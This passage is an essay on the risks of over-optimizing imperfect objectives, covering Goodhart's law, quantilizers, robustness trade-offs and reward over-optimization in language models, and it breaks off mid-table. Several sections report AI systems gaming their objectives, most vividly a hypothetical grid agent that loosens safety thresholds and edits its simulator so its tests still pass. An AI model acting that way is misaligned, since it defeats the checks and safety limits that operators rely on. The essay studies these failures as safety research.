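A commenter on *Don't Over-Optimize Things* calls the trade-off between performance and stability an "iron law" of control theory, and explains that sophisticated controllers perform well by building in assumptions about the physical world. The law isn't strict, because optimal controllers that observe the state exactly still have a stability margin. But the explanation fits Doyle's example, where the estimator uses the assumed strength of the controller's actions to predict their effects.

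Doyle later worked with the physicist Jean Carlson on a similar problem in large systems, which they called *highly optimized tolerance*. Systems tuned to perform well despite expected shocks can become extremely sensitive to unexpected ones. In their model, a forest is a square grid in which each site is either empty or has a tree. A spark lands somewhere and burns any tree it hits, along with every tree connected to that one. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards.

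If a forester plants trees at random on a grid, the yield rises until about 59% of the sites are full. Beyond that, most trees belong to one connected cluster, and a single spark can burn nearly all of them. Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, placing each where it would most increase the expected yield given where sparks usually fall. On a grid of 32 by 32 sites, the yield exceeded 90%. The empty sites formed firebreaks, which were close together where sparks were common and far apart where they were rare.

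This forest has two weaknesses that a random one lacks. A single extra tree in a firebreak lets the fire through, and if the sparks start falling elsewhere, they land in the large patches.

For a smaller example of how much tuning can gain and lose, suppose a forest has two equal halves, 90% of sparks land in the western half, and the forester can build only enough firebreaks to divide the forest into eight patches. One spark lands and burns the patch it lands in.

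| Patches (west and east) | Average loss if 90% of sparks land in the west | Average loss if 90% land in the east |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| 5 and 3 | 10.7% | 16.0% |
| 4 and 4 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Six and two is the best division if the forester is right about the sparks. Compared with an equal division, it saves 2.5% of the forest when the forecast holds and loses an extra 10.8% when the pattern is reversed, so it is better only if the chance of a reversal is below about 19%. Because losses rise slowly near the optimum, five and three gives up just 0.7% when the forecast holds, and it avoids most of the extra loss when the pattern is reversed. Carlson and Doyle describe backing off from the optimum as a common engineering strategy. They say their model isn't a realistic account of forests or any other particular system.

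In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) argue that maximizing the average yield is a mistake even if every firebreak is perfect and the sparks fall as expected. The resulting layout has very large patches where sparks are rare, and eventually one of them burns. They recalculated the best layout after giving large losses more weight than their size alone would justify. On a 128 by 128 grid, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with strong risk aversion and to 0.888 with even stronger risk aversion, but the forester no longer risked losing the whole forest. Newman and colleagues conjecture that the smaller patches would also reduce the harm from gaps in firebreaks and from changes in the sparks. They warn that avoiding large losses could lower the yield more in other models.

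The fragility may also depend on how many self-interested players do the optimizing. Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues studied the forest with several such players in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011). With more players, the forest became more uniform and its protection matched the expected sparks less closely. With an intermediate number, the forest coped well with the expected sparks and was not very fragile when the pattern of sparks changed.

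### The price of robustness

In their 2004 paper *The Price of Robustness*, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim showed how to adjust how much a plan is protected against wrong estimates. Requiring a plan to work even if every estimate is wrong in the worst direction usually sacrifices a lot of performance. Their method lets the planner choose a number, Γ, and then find the best plan that still works if any Γ of the estimates are as wrong as they can be.

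In one of their examples, the planner chooses from 200 items to make the most valuable load that weighs at most 4,000 units. Each item may weigh up to 10% more or less than its stated weight. A plan that ignores these errors has a value of 5,592 but is overweight about half the time. Protecting against all 200 errors lowers the value by 5.5%. Protecting against about 37 of them lowers it by only 1.54% and keeps the chance of an overweight load to at most 0.57%.

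Most of the protection requires only a small sacrifice because Bertsimas and Sim assume that the errors are independent, so many of them cancel out. If the scale reads 5% too low for every item, the errors don't cancel, and the load will be too heavy because the plan that protects against 37 errors leaves less than 3% of the capacity spare. The guarantee covers only the kind of error that the planner described. A planner may never learn that the scale was wrong without enough control of the setting to have it checked.

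### Small steps and stated limits

Two practices deal with such gaps between a model and the world. One is *evolutionary operation*, which the statistician George Box proposed in 1957 for factories that run the same process every day. A model of a chemical plant may recommend a temperature far from the usual one, but trying it could spoil the product. Box's method makes changes so small that the plant can still sell everything it produces. Their effects are too small to see in a single run, so the operators repeat a fixed cycle of changes until the average differences are clear. Then they move the normal settings slightly in the better direction and begin again.

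For example, operators might set the temperature and the concentration each a little above or below normal, which makes four combinations per cycle. The difference in average yield between the two warmer runs and the two cooler ones estimates the effect of temperature. If the yield varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the standard error of this estimate is 1/√n points after n cycles. A true effect of half a point is twice the standard error after 16 cycles, or 64 runs.

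This method needs both of the rule's conditions. A plant that makes one batch can't run 16 cycles, and if the raw materials change during the 64 runs, the comparison may be misleading. With enough repetition and stability, the plant can move far from its starting point, even though each step applies little pressure. Each step is also supported by evidence from the real plant. But small steps lead only to the nearest local optimum, so the operators won't discover a completely different process that would work better.

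Designers of automated vehicles can't control the streets, so they limit where and when a vehicle drives itself. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as the types of road, the area, the speeds, the weather and the time of day. A driverless taxi service might cover only one mapped district, at moderate speeds and never in snow. A vehicle with no human driver to take over also needs a way to stop safely when conditions fall outside the domain.

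The designers have picked out a part of the world where their model works well, without changing the streets. They can also test the system against a written list, which other people can dispute. Alice's firm could do the same for Bob by letting him book any licensed taxi or scheduled train under $300 and requiring him to ask about anything else. The weakness, which Savage identified in small worlds, is that a list contains only the distinctions somebody thought to include. For example, a dry road at noon may be well inside the domain even if a mattress is lying on it.

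### Scoring how messy a task is

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how uncontrolled a task is. Its researchers rated tasks on 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to make real work harder for AI agents than tests are. The factors include whether the task involves a novel situation, depends on a limited resource, requires real-time coordination or comes from a real-world setting. Each factor present adds one point.

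The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 points for messiness, and none scored above 8. Among tasks of similar length, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that task length didn't explain. Agents started from a much lower level on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on both the messier and the cleaner ones, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no model in the original data succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half.

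The score is a rough guide to control. It weights each factor equally, so a shortage of some resource counts as much as a situation nobody has met before. It also predicts how often an agent will fail at a task, but the rule depends on how much harm an agent might do while succeeding by the wrong measure, as Bob would have done by getting Alice to her meeting very quickly.

The range of tasks is another limitation. METR (2026) noted in January that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months require people to work together. In March, METR (2026) added that it had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of human work, so the results depended heavily on which kinds of task were common at each length.

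METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

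These two tasks most clearly lack prompt, reliable feedback. Newsroom America notes that developers have made much of their progress in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that this is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Without such feedback, an agent has less opportunity to learn these tasks in training and less chance of noticing its mistakes when it performs them.

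## Optimizing an objective that leaves something out

An agent without good feedback may never discover that its objective leaves out something important. Goodhart's law is about what tends to happen when it optimizes that objective anyway. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four forms:

- **Regressional:** an agent that selects high scores also selects lucky errors, as in the optimizer's curse.
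- **Extremal:** a relationship that holds for ordinary scores can break down at extreme ones. For example, *Another view of quantilizers* notes that a factory's output of paperclips is usually a sign that it is useful to its owner, but an extremely high output probably isn't.
- **Causal:** raising a proxy does nothing for the goal if the proxy doesn't cause it, just as warming a thermometer in your hand doesn't heat the room.
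- **Adversarial:** people who know the measure change their behaviour to score well on it, as when fraudsters learn which figures auditors check.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model of incomplete objectives by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, an agent has limited resources and a proxy that counts only some of the features that matter. As the agent approaches the highest possible proxy score, it drives every feature the proxy omits to its lowest possible value, because any resources still spent on those features could raise the score instead. For example, a university department that maximizes its number of publications will eventually give up originality to publish more.

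How much harm this does depends on how low the neglected features can go. In Neth's example there are two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and the true value of a situation is x + y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit the agent to situations in which

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Suppose the agent starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty and maximizes only happiness. At first it can use spare resources to raise happiness to about 3.6 without reducing beauty, which brings the total to about 6.6. To raise happiness further, it has to sacrifice beauty, and it ends with a total of 4.25, all of it happiness. If it had started with 2 units of each, the same outcome would have been a slight improvement on the starting total of 4.

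Now suppose a law keeps beauty from falling below 3. The agent stops at a total of 6.6, almost the highest possible, even though its objective still omits beauty. People can therefore make an incomplete objective safer to maximize by setting a minimum for what it omits, but they need to know which features need one.

### When errors dominate the search

If a proxy is wrong about some actions, the effect of searching harder depends on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write an action's proxy score as

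U = V + X,

where V is its true value and X is the error. They ask what happens to the average V as the agent accepts only higher and higher scores. The answer depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, this happens more slowly than in any exponential distribution.

Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent and V has no upper limit. If the error's tail is light enough, the average V rises without limit as the agent becomes more selective. If the error has a heavy tail and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average V eventually falls back to its level with no selection. A very high score then nearly always comes from a huge error, which is unrelated to the action's true value. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

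Suppose V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One proxy adds a normally distributed error of the same size to every action's score. Another scores 999 in 1,000 actions exactly right, but the remaining action exploits a loophole that adds 100 to its score.

| Accepted fraction | Average true value with normal errors | Average true value with the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
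| 10% | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| 0.2% | 2.24 | 1.68 |
| 0.1% | 2.38 | 0 |

The proxy with the loophole does better at 10% and at 1%, but collapses under stronger pressure. Good results under moderate pressure are therefore weak evidence about results under strong pressure.

Developers often try to prevent this by penalizing a language model for departing from a base model. The penalty is usually on the *KL divergence*, which measures the average departure and equals log₂(1/q) bits for a quantilizer. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the base model takes some action once in a million times, and the action's proxy score is 1,000 points above normal. An agent that takes it 1% of the time raises its average score by 10 points. The agent is 10,000 times as likely as the base model to take that action, but its KL divergence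 is only about 0.12 bits because it behaves normally the other 99% of the time.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two *reward models*, which are programs trained to score answers as people would. They used them to score tens of thousands of random and model-written texts, and separately searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the errors were light-tailed too. The researchers also thought that real errors probably depend on an answer's true value, which would violate the assumption behind their reassuring result.

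Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that errors are independent of the true value in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). In one of their examples, the true value follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and actions with lower true values tend to have larger errors. Among actions whose error is above 10, the average true value is only 0.1. Selecting hard on the proxy drives the true value towards zero, so the agent does worse than if it had chosen at random. With independent errors, it would only have lost the benefit of searching.

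### Limiting every action

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of ordinary actions. This limits how much more likely *each* action can become, which avoids the weakness of an average penalty.

Let p(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, and let H(a) be the harm that the proxy fails to count, which is never negative. The *hidden harm*, k, is the average of H(a) under the base distribution. A quantilizer takes action a with some probability P(a), and the proof of its safety bound takes two lines:

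P(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action a, so

Σ P(a)H(a) ≤ Σ p(a)H(a)/q = k/q.

An agent's expected hidden harm is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution if it chooses from the top 10%, and at most 100 times if it chooses from the top 1%.

Suppose one assistant in 1,000 would hire the speeding driver to get Alice to her meeting, and that the risks and fines would cost her $5,000 on average. If the other assistants do no hidden harm, k is $5. If Bob picks from the fastest 10% of what assistants would do, the expected harm is at most $50, and if he picks from the fastest 1%, at most $500. If he accepts only the fastest 0.1% and nothing beats the speeding driver, he hires that driver every time and the expected harm is $5,000.

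The harm reaches k/q only if all of it comes from actions that the agent accepts. If harm is unrelated to the score, it stays at k no matter how selective the agent is. The bound is useful because it holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

MIRI adds that no other strategy with the same bound achieves a higher expected score. A strategy that made any action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution could exceed the bound, because all the hidden harm might come from that action. Within this limit, the agent scores highest by making the top actions as likely as the limit allows and never taking the others, as a quantilizer does.

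To see how selective a quantilizer should be, suppose that scores in the base distribution are uniform between 0 and 1, and measure harm in the same units. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the agent is guaranteed an expected value of at least

1 − q/2 − k/q.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best accepted fraction,

q = √(2k),

as long as k is no more than one half. If k is larger, the agent should simply act as the base distribution would.

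| Accepted fraction | Guaranteed value if k = 0.005 | Guaranteed value if k = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.495 | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.79 | **0.60** |
| 10% | **0.90** | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.495 | −7.0 |

The agent should choose from the top 10% if k is 0.005 and from the top 40% if k is 0.08. Quadrupling the hidden harm doubles the best accepted fraction, which removes one bit of optimization pressure. Too much pressure can also be worse than none. Once the accepted fraction q falls to 2k, the agent is guaranteed no more than it would get by imitating ordinary behaviour, and at smaller values it is guaranteed less.

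### What the bound assumes

The proof holds no matter how the proxy is wrong, but it depends heavily on the base distribution. One requirement is that k is small. If ordinary assistants often break the law, a quantilizer that copies the fastest of them will too.

The agent also needs an accurate model of what ordinary actors do. If its model overestimates how common a dangerous plan is by a factor of 100, the agent may take that plan up to 100/q times as often as an ordinary actor would.

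The bound also requires that the same action be equally harmful whoever takes it. One trader can sell a block of shares without much effect, but a thousand copies of an agent selling the same shares at once may cause a crash. The bound applies to a single choice and can become much weaker when an agent makes a series of choices.

Finally, the proof covers only harm. MIRI warns that quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Suppose ordinary actions average 100 units of good that the proxy misses and 90 units of harm. An agent that imitates them does 10 units of net good. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% could do as much as 900 units of harm and none of the good.

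If these assumptions hold, quantilizing partly answers Armstrong's worry that a satisficer would turn itself into a maximizer. Few ordinary actors would build a maximizer, and a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as they are to build one.

### Imitate, quantilize or maximize

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when quantilizing gives the best guarantee. In its model, an action's true value is its stated score plus a hidden part that averages at least −k under the base distribution. The best strategy depends on how good or bad the hidden part could be for a single action.

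| Hidden harm from one action | Hidden benefit from one action | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Limited | Quantilize |
| Limited | Unlimited | Maximize or imitate |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Imitate |

If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, ordinary behaviour may combine enormous benefits with equally enormous harms. Any change in the odds of the agent's actions could remove the benefits and keep the harms, so the agent is safe only if it copies the base distribution exactly.

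If no action can do more than L units of harm, a maximizer is guaranteed at least the highest possible score minus L. With uniform scores, that is 1 − L, compared with 0.5 − k for an imitator, so maximizing has the better guarantee if L is less than 0.5 + k. Quantilizing offers no useful compromise here, because the hidden benefits might all come from low-scoring actions while every action a quantilizer accepts does the full L units of harm, in which case the agent might as well take the highest-scoring action.

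In a warehouse, both the hidden harm and the hidden benefit are probably limited. Suppose that one ordinary action in 1,000 does hidden harm, that no action does hidden good, and that engineers can reduce the most harm that one action can do. With uniform scores, the guarantees are:

| Most harm from one action | Hidden harm (k) | Best accepted fraction | Guarantee if quantilizing | Guarantee if maximizing |
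|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.08 | 40% | 0.60 | −79 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 10% | 0.90 | −4 |
| 0.3 | 0.0003 | 2.4% | 0.976 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.4% | 0.996 | 0.99 |

Capping the harm justifies much more optimization pressure, as the rule under examination requires. In the last row, a maximizer is guaranteed almost as much as a quantilizer and doesn't need a model of ordinary behaviour. Maximizing is therefore defensible when the cap is tight enough, even though the objective is incomplete.

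The cap must also hold for actions that no ordinary actor would take. Alice's firm might limit Bob's credit card to $300 and consider its losses capped, but an assistant who searches hard enough may find a helicopter company that will invoice the firm instead of charging the card. Engineers who have tested a limit only against ordinary mistakes can't assume that it will hold under strong optimization.

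Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies:

- A car had to get out of a valley, but its proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. The maximizing agent stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its proxy rewarded leaning forwards. The maximizer leaned until it fell over.
- In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely, which the designer didn't want.

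The imitators learned from recordings of people doing each task, and the quantilizers learned only from the recordings with the highest proxy scores. The quantilizers got better true results than the maximizers in all three tasks. In the hopping task, the quantilizer that used the top 1% of recordings also did much better than the imitator, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators. This may be due to a lack of data. There were 3,835 recordings of hopping but only 380 of pinball, so the top 1% of the pinball recordings was about four games.

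### How much a safe objective has to specify

A designer could try to write a more complete objective instead of limiting the search. Marklund and colleagues studied how much information this would take for an extremely capable agent.

In their setting, the designer fixes the proxy first. The agent then learns how its environment works and does whatever maximizes expected proxy reward. Rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about.

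Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots that are ignorant in different ways. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world beyond recognition. The researchers set a safety threshold between these two levels of performance and call any performance below it catastrophic.

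Their example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and success on simulation tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its software still passes. The designer could forbid each trick after discovering it, but there are too many to list in advance.

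The main theorem gives a minimum amount of information that a safe proxy must contain. In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. A fraction f of outcomes are safe, and each outcome has a probability a of being attainable in the agent's environment. If the agent is to reach a safe outcome with a probability of at least v, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/f) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − f))]

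bits of information about what the designer wants. The part in brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/a is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, and so has to identify safe ones for many different contingencies.

If v is one half, f is one in a thousand and a is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A company with a large collection of human judgements could supply that much. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome for the grid agent, which is a complete history of requests, data and logs, might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

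The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about another that is almost identical. Real preferences are more regular, so Alice could rule out many plans at once by telling Bob not to break the law.

Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes are grouped so that all those in a group have the same reward, but different groups are still independent. The factor 1/a then depends on how often the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given group. They argue that reaching any outcome in a group is hardly easier than reaching one particular outcome, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same situations. A broad group, such as "Alice arrives safely by taxi", includes many different histories, at least one of which is attainable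 almost every day, so the factor could be close to 1. Whether a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information therefore depends on how broadly the designer's preferences generalize, and they leave a full treatment of that to future work.

They also proved a more encouraging result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*. If some of the agent's default policies are better than others, then however little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some positive amount of pressure together do better than no optimization. Telling Bob to take the faster of the taxi and the train conveys very little about what Alice wants, but it is better than having him toss a coin. In the uniform example, a quantilizer's best guarantee is also higher than an imitator's whenever k is less than one half.

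A sufficiently misleading proxy can do harm even at low pressure. The law doesn't imply that every proxy is useful, or specify how much pressure the designer should apply.

### Can anyone locate the breaking point?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance how much optimization pressure is too much. They start from the finding that the effect of strong pressure depends on how the tail of the proxy's error compares with the tail of the true goal. People can't write down their true goal as a formula, so they can't calculate the error or its tail. For general-purpose AI, Maier and colleagues think harmful tails are a plausible default, because errors can grow along every dimension the objective leaves unconstrained. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization and could impose one by stopping training early or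 restricting what a model can represent.

However, people often recognize a bad answer even if they can't define a good one, so they can increase the pressure gradually and check a sample of the results at each stage. In the loophole example, more pressure makes the loophole both more dangerous and easier to find, because a larger share of the selected actions exploit it. Only one ordinary action in 1,000 does, so someone who checked 300 of them would have a 74% chance of missing the loophole. If they checked 300 actions from the top 1%, about 30 would exploit it.

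This kind of testing works only if people can recognize the harm and tolerate it happening during the test. Testing on a real power grid would be a poor way to find out how much optimization pressure leads an agent to cause a blackout, though testing in a realistic simulation might work. Maier and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for harms that are rare, severe or hard to notice.

It also creates a difficulty for their own proposal, because if nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can be sure that a fixed limit is below it. The limit needs some other justification, such as the quantilizer's bound, which limits expected harm even if the breaking point is unknown. But someone still has to estimate k, and a short record of ordinary behaviour may not include the rare disasters that contribute most to it.

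### Measurements in language models

Language models are convenient for measuring the point where more optimization starts to make results worse, because a bad answer in a test does little damage. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton developed the standard method in 2022. They used a large reward model as a "gold" standard in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its judgements, and optimized answers against the proxies. As the answers moved away from the base model, the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then fell.

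Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the right amount of pressure depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. In their theory, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The proxy learns from M comparisons, each recording which of two answers is better. If p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question, and K is the limit on KL divergence in units of natural logarithms, the average improvement in true reward is at most

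σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

When K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), further pressure can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. One more bit of useful pressure therefore requires about twice as many comparisons, and ten more bits require about a thousand times as many.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It held for best-of-n sampling and for another method that shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers. It also held when the comparisons were noisy.

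This gives the rule some support. If each use of a method produces one new comparison, ten times as many uses justify about 3.3 more bits of pressure. It also weakens the claim that nobody can predict the breaking point, since the formula relates that point to the amount of data. However, in these experiments the large reward model defined what counted as a good answer, so its comparisons left nothing out. If human judges consistently fail to notice some kind of harm, collecting more of their comparisons won't help.

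Depending on the proxy, true quality can rise and then fall as selection gets harder, fall from the start, or fall before it rises. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting harder never makes the result worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies conditions under which quality has at most one turning point as n increases in best-of-n sampling. Under those conditions, once quality falls after rising, it won't recover at a larger n. A developer can then find the best n by increasing it gradually, but will recognize it only after going slightly past it.

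The decline can come early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal reasoning with reinforcement learning. Between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 percentage points lower than before training: 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

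At the 45th step, the recorded KL divergence from the original model was still below 0.01. Training software often reports this figure per token, so the divergence over a whole answer may have been much larger. A developer relying on the recorded figure to warn of problems would have seen little cause for concern.

Developers can also over-optimize a prompt without changing the model. Wahi describes a system that looked for defects and explained its findings to an automated judge. A revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the approval rate for the explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. A short edit like this can change a model's behaviour substantially, so limiting the length of edits doesn't reliably limit optimization pressure. The system also uses the same prompt for every later input, so the effect recurs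 each time.

One defence is to have the agent discount scores that have little basis. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) estimates the reward model's uncertainty about each of n candidate answers, subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty from the answer's score, and picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. The correction in the coin-box example worked similarly. The method should help when a hard search turns up strange answers with high estimated uncertainty. It offers less protection when the reward model is wrong but the estimated uncertainty is low, as might happen with an answer full of plausible legal citations.

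## Repetition and control in one model, with hard cases

Search effort and hidden harm both limit how selective an agent should be, but repetition affects them differently. An agent only has to search once, however often it uses the result, whereas a harmful method does harm every time it is used. A small model, made for this text as an unpublished illustration, shows how the two combine.

Suppose an agent draws methods from the base distribution until one meets a threshold, then uses that method n times. Each draw subtracts c from its payoff. If a fraction q of methods in the distribution meet the threshold, this satisficer chooses exactly as a quantilizer does, at random from the top fraction q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) defines its quantilizing agent similarly. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random among the states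 whose observed reward reaches a set level.

With scores uniform between 0 and 1, the accepted methods score 1 − q/2 on average, and finding one takes 1/q draws on average. The quantilizer's bound limits the expected hidden harm to k/q per use. The expected value per use is therefore at least

1 − q/2 − (k + c/n)/q,

which is highest at

q* = √(2(k + c/n)).

If k + c/n is more than one half, q* exceeds 1, and the agent should take the first method it draws. Even then the guaranteed value is below zero, so an agent that can decline the task without penalty should decline it.

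With c = 0.08, the best accepted fractions are:

| Uses | k = 0.08 | k = 0.005 | k = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 41% | 40% |
| 16 | 41% | 14% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 10% | 1.0% |

Repetition justifies more optimization pressure, but hidden harm limits how much. When k is 0.005, the search cost per use falls to the level of the hidden harm at 16 uses (n = c/k). Repetition beyond that can justify at most another half bit of pressure. Justifying more requires lowering k through better control or a better objective.

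Control also makes little difference by itself when search takes a lot of effort. For a single use, cutting the hidden harm from 0.005 to 0.00005 barely changes the answer, because the effort of search is much larger than either harm. If search took a thousandth of the effort, a single use would justify as much pressure as 1,000 uses do in the table, and control would matter a great deal.

Higher stakes also lower c, because c is measured in units of the payoff from one use. But if the possible harm grows along with the payoff, k stays the same.

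### When repetition calls for less pressure

*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilizers with a large heap of apples, only one of which is rotten. Someone who picks an apple at random is very likely to get a good one. The risk grows with the number of picks. If one apple in 1,000 is rotten, a single pick has a 0.1% chance of finding it, but 1,000 picks, each from a new heap, have a 63% chance of finding at least one rotten apple.

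The formula for q* ignores this accumulation because it compares harm per use with benefit per use. Suppose instead that the total expected harm must stay within a limit, B. Over n uses, the expected harm could be as much as nk/q, so the agent needs

q ≥ nk/B.

With k = 0.000001 and B = 0.01, the agent can choose from the top 1% if it will use the method 100 times. At 10,000 uses it has to imitate ordinary behaviour, and beyond that even imitation could exceed the limit. If c is still 0.08, the search cost and the limit together give:

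| Uses | Best fraction without the limit | Smallest fraction within the limit | Fraction to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.01% | 40% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 1% | 4.0% |
| 250 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |

The right amount of pressure rises with repetition up to about 250 uses, then falls.

A fixed limit needs justification, because the benefits also grow with every use. A bank has a reason for one, since losses greater than its reserves would put it out of business, but a warehouse that occasionally loses a few minutes doesn't. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that people should think of each moral decision as part of a larger series, and that all but the most risk-averse would then prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. By that reasoning, the agent should use q* and ignore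 the limit. The argument is much weaker if one loss can end the series, or if the losses all come at once.

Repetition can also increase the hidden harm itself. A commenter on *When to use quantilization* suggested paying teachers for getting their students' test scores past a cutoff, so that good teachers wouldn't need to teach to the test. Someone replied that all the teachers might exploit the test as far as they could, so there may be no limit to how much the scores overstate what students have learned. The longer a school uses the same kind of test, the more time teachers have to find out how to exploit it.

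The quantilizer's bound gets far worse when harm depends on several choices together. Suppose a dangerous valve opens if someone enters the right five-digit code. A person pressing digits at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. An agent with q = 0.1 always presses whichever of the ten digits its proxy scores highest. If those happen to be the right digits, it will always open the valve. Each correct digit becomes 10 times as likely, so the whole code becomes 100,000 times as likely. For n separate choices, the multiplier can be as large as (1/q)^n.

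The agent can avoid this by ranking whole sequences and picking one from the top 10%, which makes any code at most 10 times as likely but lowers the agent's score. With two choices and uniform scores, an agent that picks from the top 10% each time averages 0.95 per choice and can make a pair up to 100 times as likely. If it picks from the top 10% of pairs instead, it averages 0.85 and makes any pair at most 10 times as likely. The agent doesn't need to rank whole sequences if the harms of separate choices add up, because the expected harm of each choice is still at most k/q.

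### When feedback lowers the hidden harm

More repetition can justify more pressure if people use what they learn to correct the objective. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) writes that some failures of AI models appear only once the models are exposed to the full range of real use. The post reports that reasoning models can find and diagnose such failures from how users respond.

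Suppose corrections make the hidden harm of each use inversely proportional to the number of uses so far, so the second use does half as much harm as the first and the third does a third as much. Over 10,000 uses, the total is then only about 10 times the harm of the first use, instead of 10,000 times. With the earlier figures for k and B, the agent could choose from the top 0.1% of ordinary methods, whereas without corrections it would have to imitate. The assumed decline in harm is optimistic, because users can report only the harms they notice, and developers have to make each correction before most of the later uses.

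For a one-time task, people can lower the hidden harm by thinking harder about what they want before they start searching. *Don’t Over-Optimize Things* recommends spending 3% to 30% of the time available for an activity on this. In its toy example, every doubling of the time spent on reflection makes the result 10% better. If the result is also proportional to the time left for the activity itself, then reflecting for a fraction r of the total time gives a value proportional to

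r^0.1375 × (1 − r),

which is highest when r is about 12%.

### Four hard cases

The repetition count usually indicates how many uses the effort of a search is spread over, how many chances people have to learn, and how many chances the agent has to do harm. In some cases these three numbers are very different.

| | Uses that share the search | Chances to learn | Worst result of one use |
|---|---|---|---|
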